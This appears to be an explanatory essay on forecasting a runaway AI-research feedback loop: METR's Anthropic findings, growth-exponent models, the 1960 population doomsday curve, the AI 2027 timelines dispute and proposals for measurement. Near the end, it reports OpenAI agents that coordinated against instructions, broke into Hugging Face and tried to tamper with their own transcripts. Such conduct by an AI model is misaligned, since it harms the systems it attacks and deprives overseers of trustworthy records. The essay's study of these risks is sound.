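On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably didn't meet it. Both statements can be true because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. In the filing, Anthropic based its decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

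This rule is sensible because test scores improve only after the research behind a model is finished, so a company that waited for them would recognise an acceleration late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that this had already happened to it. But the announcement adds little to METR's evidence about the present pace, because Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

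Meeting the threshold also doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because the policy doesn't require the doubling to continue without more staff and chips.

### Why the shares rose faster than the pace

Claude went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's code to writing most of it, and the work it leads grew at least 26-fold in six months. Even on METR's estimate, the pace of progress only doubled, and that took longer. These figures conflict less than they appear to.

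Amdahl's law partly explains this, since the work left to people still takes as long as before. Suppose the work that Claude leads used to take up 26% of staff time and now takes none. If nothing else changed, the staff could do 1/0.74 times as much, an increase of about 35%. In practice, they spend some of the saved time supervising the AI.

Labour is also only one input to research. The table shows how much total research effort rises when everyone in a laboratory becomes more productive but the compute for experiments stays the same. It uses the same kind of formula that Ho and Whitfill applied to labour and compute.

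| Uplift of the staff | Rise in effort if labour counts for a third | Rise in effort if labour counts for half |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 4-fold | 1.6-fold | 2-fold |
| 8-fold | 2-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12-fold | 2.3-fold | 3.5-fold |

If labour counts for a third, an eightfold uplift doubles research effort. The 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October is therefore compatible with progress only a little more than twice as fast, but this doesn't confirm either number. The staff may have overestimated their uplift by a wide margin, and labour's share is uncertain.

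Work also piles up wherever people are still involved. Anthropic reports that its employees now produce more code than they can easily review, and far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. One employee described giving Claude ten ideas to see which ones work. This takes little effort and helps find promising directions, but it can increase the number of experiments much faster than the number of discoveries.

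AI's share of the code can rise even when AI replaces no one. If a team keeps writing 100,000 lines of code a month while agents add 400,000 lines of tools that nobody had thought worth the effort, AI writes 80% of the code. But if those tools are only slightly useful, the team's research will hardly speed up.

### How far up the ladder?

There is strong evidence that AI can do the less demanding parts of AI research. AI now writes most of the code at leading companies and finishes many tasks that take people hours. The best agents are far faster than people at improving a number that a computer can check, but they aren't yet reliable enough to work unsupervised. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another Claude model did the scoring.

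Research tasks that take days under human direction are at the edge of what AI can do. This level includes the automated research intern that OpenAI claims to have and much of the work that Claude leads. But the agents needed help, and the original authors rejected two results, which suggests that AI's abilities at this level vary a lot from task to task.

There is much less evidence that AI can choose good problems. Claude's suggestions in difficult research sessions have been getting better, which is an early sign, but they concern the next step of an investigation that a person had already started. Picking a direction for the next six months is a different skill, and none of the published tests measures it.

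AI doesn't run the whole process of building a model either. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR judged that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The system card for Mythos 5.2 says that the model does not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

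## Why would such a loop be hard to forecast?

A forecast of a runaway loop can be wrong about when the loop starts, how fast and how far it goes, or what the world is like afterwards. Getting one right helps little with the others. Vinge, for example, gave a range of dates for greater-than-human intelligence but thought nobody could describe the world that would follow. An economist might calculate how fast progress would accelerate after full automation without knowing when full automation will happen.

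Different aspects of the loop are hard to forecast for different reasons. When it starts depends on which abilities AI research requires and when AI acquires them. How fast and how far AI then improves depends on the returns to research, the length of each round and the limit on improvement, all of which are poorly measured. What happens afterwards depends largely on what very capable AI systems, or the people who control them, try to do.

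### Predicting the result without the moves

Vinge argued that predicting a much cleverer mind would require being as clever as it is. His argument concerns the world after such a mind exists, and it is sound for predictions of detail. A weak chess player who could foresee each of a grandmaster's moves could play those moves, and would then be as good as a grandmaster.

But the weak player can still predict that the grandmaster will win. This prediction becomes more reliable as the gap in skill widens, even though the grandmaster's moves become harder to foresee. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99%.

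The reply works for chess because everyone knows what the grandmaster wants and what the rules allow. For AI, it supports only conditional predictions. If a system is far more capable than its opponents in some contest and is trying to win, it will probably win. The reply doesn't help us predict what the system would try to do, or what would happen if several such systems had different goals, so Vinge's limit on forecasting still applies to both questions.

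None of this makes the start or speed of the loop unpredictable. Until AI is much cleverer than people, forecasting it means predicting growth rates, chips and working hours, which are hard to predict for more ordinary mathematical and measurement reasons.

### Small differences near the threshold

The loop's future depends heavily on the growth exponent, *p*, especially when *p* is close to 1. The table shows five hypothetical loops whose first doubling takes six months. The second column gives the matching returns to research, *r*, assuming AI researchers never duplicate one another's work.

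| *p* | *r* | Time to a thousandfold improvement | Time until the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.9 years | never |
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 years | never |
| 1.1 | 1.11 | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.25 | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.4 | 1.67 | 1.9 years | 2.1 years |

Raising *p* from 1.1 to 1.2 roughly halves the time to infinity. Lowering it from 1.1 to 0.95 removes the date altogether.

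Existing measurements are much too rough to determine which of these rows applies. Ho and Whitfill's range for *r* in language models is 1.07 to 3.21. With the same six-month first doubling and no duplication, the equation reaches infinity after about 11 years at the bottom of that range and after 16 months at the top. Their range for computer vision is 0.73 to 2.09. At the bottom of that range the equation never reaches infinity, and at the top it does so after about 20 months. If a shortage of compute for experiments cuts every estimate of *r* to a third, the equation never reaches infinity for nearly all values in both ranges.

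Watching the loop for a couple of years wouldn't help much in forecasting it. The first four doublings take about 22 months at a *p* of 1.1 and 25 months at 0.95. Over the first 22 months, software would improve about 4.6-fold a year at 1.1 and 3.8-fold at 0.95. That difference is small compared with the spread in published estimates of recent algorithmic progress, which range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Ord concludes that the loop's future will be extremely hard to determine from data if the measured values are anywhere near the border.

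The dates in the thousandfold column range from about two years to about six, which is a wide spread but still usable. The date at which the model reaches infinity is its most sensitive result and also its least useful, since nobody expects AI to reach infinity.

### What a finite stretch of data can't show

Perfect measurements wouldn't solve the problem, because whether growth is singular depends on all the doublings, and observers only ever see the first few.

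A loop's early record can mislead forecasters because *p* can change. Suppose *p* is 0.95 until software has improved a thousandfold, which takes 5.9 years. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, so observers reasonably conclude that the loop is fading. Then AI learns to choose research problems well, *p* rises to 1.2, and the equation reaches infinity about five years later. In another loop, *p* starts at 1.2 and software improves a thousandfold in 2.9 years, but then a shortage of chips lowers *p* to 0.95. That loop never reaches infinity, although its early growth looked like a runaway.

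Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the formula, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth. His example is a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In the economists' models, such growth would have to be hyperbolic. But if the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as *e* raised to the power 0.05*t*<sup>2</sup>, where *t* is the number of months. This growth is very fast, but the measure stays finite at every date.

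Forecasters can avoid the problem by assuming that *p* never changes. A measured *p* above 1 then guarantees a singularity, but only because they have assumed that *p* keeps its measured value beyond the range anyone has observed.

Ord still counts a measured *p* above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also look at how *p* has been changing, and at how quickly and how far the rounds of the loop can shorten. A trend in *p* is often more informative than its current value. In the example of the fading loop, the first warning would have been a rise in *p*.

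### Which scale?

Whether progress seems to be speeding up can depend on the units, as it did with the chess ratings. The table tracks an imaginary chess program that gains 100 Elo points a year on an opponent of fixed strength, with draws ignored.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
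| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

When a player's ability grows steadily, the share of games they win rises more and more slowly. Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, which resembles that share, so benchmark scores may flatten while the underlying ability keeps growing steadily.

For the question of a singularity, it matters whether we measure performance by the odds of winning or by the share of games won, because the odds can rise without limit but the share can't exceed 100%. Using Elo points instead of odds makes no difference to this question.

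METR's time horizons can also become infinite, even without the perfect reliability that Ord associates with this. An 80% time horizon is infinite if the model succeeds more than 80% of the time on tasks of every length. Suppose a model succeeds on 75% of very long software tasks and its successor succeeds on 85%. The 80% time horizon would jump from a finite number to infinity, while the success rate on those tasks would rise by 10 points.

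### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois calculated in *Science* that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. This is the best-known forecast based on singular growth.

Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate and can work together against their environment, so a larger population might grow at a faster percentage rate. They made the speed of growth proportional to a power of the population and fitted the equation to 24 estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. The exponent came out at about 2, far above the threshold of 1. The solution was:

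*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>

Here *N* is the number of people, *t* is the year, and 2026.87 is the middle of November 2026. In this formula, the population doubles each time the time left until that date halves. From 1960, the next doublings were due in about 1993, 2010 and 2018.

The formula typically differed from the historical estimates by about 7%, and Willms calls the model "surprisingly accurate" in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. At first, it also worked well for years that von Foerster hadn't seen. Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and according to Willms the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994. The table compares the formula with the dates on which the United Nations marked each new billion.

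| Date | Population in the formula | United Nations figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| October 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6 billion |
| October 2011 | 12 billion | 7 billion |
| November 2022 | 45 billion | 8 billion |

*End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure from the curve to around 2000, while Alexander (2019), in *1960*, dates it to the 1960s. Both dates make sense, because the growth rate left the curve long before the population did. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the late 1960s and then fell. The formula required less than 2% at that time, so the population stayed above the curve for decades after its growth had begun to slow. By 2000 the formula required 3.7% a year, and by late 2022 about 25%.

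Alexander explains the failure as a broken feedback loop. More people had produced more technology, which had supported more people. In the twentieth century, technology kept improving, but people in richer countries had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to faster population growth. Nobody could have predicted from two thousand years of population figures when the loop would break.

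Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their doomsday date of 2026 a margin of only five and a half years. That margin covered the scatter of the data around their curve but not the possibility that the curve itself was wrong. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that changing the exponent in the growth equation from 2 to about 1.85 still fits the data reasonably well and moves doomsday to around 2100. The fit was judged by eye, but it illustrates that a date more than 70 years later can agree with nearly the same history.

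An ordinary Friday on 13 November 2026 would not be evidence about AI, because the population formula has nothing to do with computers. Its date falls in a year when AI laboratories talk about runaway progress only by coincidence. The formula's failure does show that a singular curve can fit for two thousand years and then go wrong within a few decades. Accelerating loops can still be real, since population growth sped up from a small fraction of 1% a year to about 2% before the loop broke.

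It also doesn't show that a loop in AI research would break in the same place. AIs that do research don't need to be born and brought up, and Alexander suggests that AI could revive the old acceleration by turning money into researchers. That would restore the step that failed, but other steps could still fail, for example if research gets harder faster than the AI workforce grows.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 curve

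In 2025, another singular curve caused a dispute, this time about when the loop might start. *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April, came with a model of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that could do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model extrapolated METR's 80% time horizons to estimate when they would be long enough for such a system.

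The model gave a weight of about 45% to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, equivalent to a growth exponent of about 1.15. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, it and all the later ones fit into 45 months. With a reduction of 15% they would fit into 30 months, and with 8% into 56. The model added the effect of AI helping with AI research separately, which brought the dates closer still.

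In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique. Titotal objected that the curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting time horizon, so an AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would get there as soon as one that could manage 15 minutes. Titotal also argued that the reasons for choosing the curve were weak, that it fitted past data badly once the model's other speedups were included, and that many other curves fit METR's data equally well. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders could arrive within a year, within ten years or never.

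In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) conceded several mistakes. The most important was in how they modelled AI's speedup of research on the way to a superhuman coder. They had assumed the speedup factor would rise from 1.1 to 8.5, and their code put the halfway value at about 3.1. They had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a factor of about 1.9 halfway. Correcting this delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections and improvements together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's settings, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

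They also admitted that a widely shared graph wasn't an output of the model and contained its own bug. They agreed with titotal that many curves fit the data.

But they defended the assumption that time horizons accelerate, and said they should have given it more than 45% weight. One argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such a system with finite computing and research, the curve must reach infinity at some point. The other argument is that long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. A system that can do a 1,000-year task might therefore need to learn very little to do a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require a lot of new specialised knowledge.

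These arguments make it plausible that the curve eventually bends upwards, but they don't establish when. Lifland and colleagues allow that growth could stay close to exponential until just before the end, though they think this less likely. From his own experience of programming, Lifland expects the bend to become substantial for tasks that take weeks to months. The model started with a time horizon of 15 minutes, so the data available then were far below the range where he expects most of the effect. He also found that their formula accelerates faster at short horizons than he would intuitively expect, but kept it because he couldn't find a better one that was equally simple.

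Their answer to the 15-nanosecond objection has the same weakness. They point out that a weaker model should start further back on the curve, with a longer doubling time, and so reach infinity later. This is a sensible way to use the formula, but it makes the forecast depend on how the doubling time changes with capability, which nobody has measured.

Titotal also thought nobody should base life decisions on such a model. Lifland and colleagues answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast, and that an imperfect model may be better than intuition alone. Someone who decides to go to law school and ignores advanced AI, for example, is in effect assuming that it is far away. *The practical value of flawed models* praised titotal's technical work but found the philosophical conclusions overconfident. A rough model can show that an early date deserves some weight, but a median that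 moves by 27 months when its makers correct and improve the model shouldn't carry much more weight than that.

### What can still be forecast

Upper limits on progress are easier to forecast than its path. A minimum generation time sets one such limit. If each round takes at least three months and improves software at most fourfold, software could improve no more than 256-fold in a year, however clever the AI researchers became. But a new method might make rounds shorter or gains larger, and the limit would then no longer hold. This is why Ord wants generation times measured carefully and suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report them, particularly for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

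Computing power is another limit. Chip factories and large data centres take years to build, so forecasters can estimate how much compute will exist a year or two ahead much better than they can estimate what software will do with it. From that, they can calculate how many copies of a given AI system or how many large experiments a laboratory could run at once. Better software would allow more copies, but at any given level of efficiency the hardware sets a maximum.

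Forecasts can also be conditional. "AI progress will run away in 2029" combines guesses about when automation happens, how strong the returns are and what holds the loop back. Saying what would follow from each combination is more useful, because people who disagree can then see which number they disagree about. Someone who thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.95 or 1.2 can't give an average date for reaching infinity, because at 0.95 that never happens. But if the first doubling takes six months, they can say that a thousandfold improvement is equally likely to take about three years or about six.

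The early stages are the most predictable. Across the five loops in the table of growth exponents, the first two doublings take between 10.5 and 12.2 months, so people with very different views of the loop should make almost the same forecast for its first year. The fastest loop reaches its tenth doubling four years before the slowest. Even the early forecast depends on knowing how long the first doubling takes, and handing research over to AI could itself change the pace abruptly.

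## Have forecasts of the loop been any good, and what would give warning?

Most forecasts of a runaway loop can't be scored yet, because they concern events due between 2028 and the middle of the century. An exception is I. J. Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century, which none did. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has about four years left. Forecasts about the stages before a loop have been tested more, but success at those is weak evidence of skill at forecasting the loop.

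### Forecasts that have come due

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey of predictions about that year. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than people who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be chance. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what follows, because large gains on benchmarks may or may not lead to wider effects. For example, Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* had a median date of about 2031 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) when Epoch AI wrote its example, whereas the researcher Ege Erdil has argued for a wait of several decades.

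The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters usually make similar forecasts. For example, the capacity of the world's largest data centres was 36 gigawatts in 2024, and the median forecasts for the end of 2030 were 92 gigawatts from experts and 86 from superforecasters. When the two groups disagree, experts tend to predict more progress.

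Superforecasters expected faster progress on time horizons than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median superforecaster chose 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

All three dates may be too late. In early 2025, the best model's 80% time horizon on METR's tests was about 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, and Tadepalli notes that the two have doubled at the same rate. If the ratio still holds, Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of at least 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of at least four hours in March 2026. At the pace since 2023, the 80% horizon would have doubled to at least eight hours by August. METR's current tasks are too short to confirm this, because an 80% horizon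 of eight hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 32 hours, so the event could happen years before anyone can score the forecast.

In 2022, Christiano forecast that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, it would be worth at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields. This forecast may be among the next that can be tested, as METR thinks AI has brought Anthropic close to that doubling. The evidence about AI's value is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They also cite an estimate that chatbots are worth far more to their users than companies earn from them, so revenue alone would understate AI's value.

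### Forecasts of the loop itself

*Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (METR, August 2025) reports a small pilot study in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI research was to accelerate rapidly. They also asked what the participants would predict if certain tests of AI came out in particular ways. This can help identify warning signs, because if a test's result would barely change people's forecasts, they don't regard it as much of a warning.

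The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. To see how demanding this is, suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold. At three times that pace, three years of growth would happen in one, a gain of nearly 2,500-fold. If training compute still grew only 4.5-fold, algorithms would have to become about 550 times as efficient in a year.

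METR later found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which makes the 8% look low. ECI scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the rate at which scores rise is similar to doubling the growth rate of effective compute. But METR studied only one company and wouldn't be surprised if that company's true speed-up were only 1.3 times. The experts' 20% is also fragile, because it is the median of eight answers and so depends on the middle two.

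The outcome in 2029 won't settle which group forecasts better. If the acceleration happens, the experts will have given it 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If it doesn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome only 1.15 times the probability that the experts did.

Other forecasts describe different events, some of which are much harder to check.

| Forecast | Event | Date or chance | What it would take to score it |
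|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot study, 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 20% (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) by 2029 | Good estimates of compute and efficiency at leading companies |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its successor by itself | 60% by the end of 2028 | A test of what AI could do without people |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI automates research projects that take months | Mid-2028, from a tentative extrapolation | Projects of that length with clear results |
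| Lifland's corrected *AI 2027* model, 2025 | A superhuman coder exists | Median of November 2029 | A comparison with a company's best engineer |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI exists | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Agreement among most of the panel |

Clark's forecast, which Cunningham and colleagues report, is about what an AI system could do. A company with such a system might still keep people involved for safety, so an observer might see no change when the forecast came true.

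### Why the dates are so far apart

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could take over AI research long before it reached that standard in law, teaching and management, so Clark's forecast and the panel's could both be right.

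The panel's dates also assume that AGI will exist before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of existing by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so AGI would become more likely than not closer to 2060 than to 2050.

Some of the survey's questions ask people to predict what the panel will conclude, which may differ from what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, found an error involving such a question. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records the correction. Asking for a panel's verdict makes it possible to score forecasts about a vague event, but readers can easily mistake the result for a direct forecast of the event.

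Requirements for speed, cost and reliability also change the forecast dates. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used METR's definition of a time horizon but added that AI must finish the task at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. An AI system that completed a month's work for ten times a researcher's pay would satisfy METR's definition but not the forecast's.

The extrapolation to mid-2028 depends heavily on how reliable the AI has to be. Chan and colleagues based it on METR's 50% horizons, whose doubling time fell from about seven months to about three. The table gives estimates of when AI could do a project that takes a person three months, or 500 working hours. They start from a 50% horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 and assume that the 80% horizon stays a quarter as long.

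| Doubling time | Succeeds half the time | Succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | November 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | February 2029 | April 2030 |

Mid-2028 is therefore a reasonable estimate if the recent trend continues, but a return to the older trend would delay the more reliable system by almost two years. Success on METR's tasks would not guarantee success in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems can do well on benchmarks without making people more productive.

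### What researchers should measure first

Better data could narrow these disagreements, and Tadepalli has worked out which data would help most. In his model, progress accelerates in 49% of simulations with staff and chips held fixed. For each input, he calculated how much of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates would disappear if researchers knew that input exactly but not the others.

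| Input | Uncertainty that knowing it would remove |
|---|---|
| Rate of efficiency progress | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 11% |
| Division of research between short and long tasks | 2% |
| How well some tasks can make up for others | 2% |
| Software's share of the growth in time horizons | 1% |
| Growth of time horizons | less than 1% |
| Everything except efficiency progress, together | 24% |

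After the 45% and the 24%, the remaining 31% depends on how efficiency progress combines with the other inputs. For example, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency suggests stronger returns if research staff grew slowly than if it grew quickly.

The growth of time horizons comes last, although it is one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. In most of the simulations, capability already improves fast enough, so a more exact growth figure would rarely change the result. Time horizons are more useful for judging when AI will be able to do a given research task than whether the loop will then run away.

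Tadepalli's ranking covers only the inputs in his model, which leaves out compute for experiments. How well AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments also belongs near the top of the ranking. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of this led to opposite conclusions about whether a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could have an explosion.

Efficiency progress is hard to measure because it varies by task. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the test. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware. The study Tadepalli trusts most removes that part and estimates an efficiency gain of 3.2-fold a year on one science test, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 6.8. It covers April 2024 to November 2025, while his figure for staff growth mostly starts in late 2022,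 so the ratio between the two figures compares different periods.

Companies could improve these estimates by publishing how much compute they have used to train each model since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for efficiency measurements at several model sizes, because a rapid gain that appears only in the largest training runs could be a false sign of a loop running on software alone.

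### Signs that the loop is getting stronger

Cunningham and colleagues think the most important measurement is arguably the strength of the loop, along with an estimate of when it might pass 1. Their rough estimate is that each ECI point adds 9% to research effort, below the threshold of 15%. That figure relies on engineers' own estimates of their uplift, so they suggest replacing it with a randomised trial of how much researchers gain from a more capable model.

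Such a trial would have to be large if the two models were close in ability. If output typically varies between research teams by a factor of about 1.6, a company would need about 200 teams with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% gain. If the models were five points apart, the same gain per point would double output, and about eight teams with each model would be enough to detect it. Telling a gain of 9% per point from one of 15% would take about 55 teams with each model. A result below the threshold could also go out of date quickly, since the value of a point is probably rising.

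Knowing how laboratories divide their spending would help estimate the return to research. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, a 1% increase in an input that takes up 20% of its research budget should raise research effort by 0.2%. Suppose that in one year staff, compute for experiments and algorithmic efficiency all triple, while the compute used to run AI researchers grows 100-fold. If running AI researchers takes up 5% of spending, research effort grows 3.6-fold and the return is 0.86. If it takes up 20%, effort grows sixfold and the return is 0.61.

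A rising share of spending on AI researchers would also suggest that a company finds them more useful. But the company could be wrong, and the share would then reflect its hopes. Dollar totals can also mislead, because the price of compute falls quickly while salaries don't. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish an index of their research costs alongside their total spending, and to break down their staff by seniority and by whether they are researchers or engineers.

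Another sign would be the fraction of research advances that come from AI, which Chan and colleagues suggest using, together with the pace of algorithmic progress, to detect when an explosion begins. It measures research progress more directly than AI's share of the code does, but in a simple tally a small speed-up and a new training method would count the same. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how much progress another dollar buys when spent on AI agents, on people, or on the two working together. If agents kept producing advances as spending rose, instead of levelling off as they did on NanoGPT, that would be a stronger warning than a high AI share of easy improvements.

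Ord wants laboratories to report generation times, because shorter ones would show that each round of the loop is taking less time. Doubling times can't show this, because they also shrink when each round brings a larger gain. Release dates are a poor substitute for generation times, because companies use models internally before selling them and can release models more often by including fewer improvements in each. Laboratories would have to report the time from starting work on a new training method until the resulting model helps develop the next method.

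### Experiments companies could run now

Some of the most valuable measurements don't require waiting for an acceleration. Ho and Whitfill called for experiments in a 2025 article because past data can't settle whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial of labour and compute, which would test this directly but cost a lot. They also propose a cheaper version, in which a company varies the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people.

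For example, a company could give some teams ten times as many agents as others but the same number of chips for experiments. If the teams with more agents made much more progress, that would be evidence that AI labour can make up for scarce experiments. If they made hardly any more, either compute or the agents' own weaknesses could be the reason, and repeating the trial with a better model or more chips would help show which. A month-long trial might still miss a compute bottleneck if teams could manage with small experiments during that month and needed a large training run only later.

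Interviews can be an even easier way to find where AI is weak. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking laboratory staff carefully designed open questions about what AI does badly in research. If staff stopped naming the choice of research directions as a weakness, that would be an early hint that AI had begun to do work that now depends on people. But staff might also stop naming it because they no longer checked whether AI did it badly.

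### What stays inside the companies

Only part of this is public. Anthropic has published an index showing the share of its research work at each level of automation, but Tadepalli couldn't use it in his model because Anthropic hasn't released the list of tasks or the rating of each one. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding with AI grew 100-fold, but it didn't report the share itself. Companies disclose little about how they divide their research spending, and outsiders' estimates of training compute have become uncertain for models since 2024.

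Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting rules won't fill these gaps. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice, they say, either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to measure. They want governments to consider requiring standard reports, and possibly independent evaluators who would either work inside the companies or test models before the companies use them internally. American nuclear regulators and bank supervisors already do something similar.

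Inside access would also help with a problem that no reporting form can solve. As AI does more of the research, it produces more of the records people use to judge its progress. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests coordinated and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. People who do less of the research may also lose the expertise they need to notice problems.

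### How much notice would there be?

If the loop were fast, a warning sign that measured only acceleration would come late. The table uses Chan and colleagues' equation for a fully automated laboratory to calculate the time from full automation until progress reaches various multiples of its original pace. It holds the returns to research at 1.4 and the first doubling of software at 4.5 months, and varies λ, which is lower when researchers duplicate more of one another's work.

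| Pace of progress | λ = 1.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.5 months | 13 months | 24 months |
| 3 times | 13 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 5 times | 15 months | 20 months | 39 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 23 months | 44 months |

METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If evaluators began a similar assessment on the day the pace doubled, in the fastest case the pace would be nearly three times the original when they finished, leaving about five months before it reached ten times. A company that reported twice a year and took three months to prepare each report might disclose the doubling nine months late. In the fastest case, the pace would already have passed ten times the original by then. In the slowest case, it would be just over three times the original, with almost a year left before it reached ten times.

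Full automation could come with much more notice, because AI would first have to take over the remaining parts of research. But that could also happen quickly. The rise in the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude leads took only six months, so a yearly report could have missed all of it.

Experiments on the bottlenecks could therefore give the earliest warning, since companies can run them while people still do much of the research. Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare responses and carry them out as evidence arrives. A rule that required two consecutive annual reports of acceleration would take effect too late to help in the fastest case, where the pace rises tenfold in less than a year and a half.
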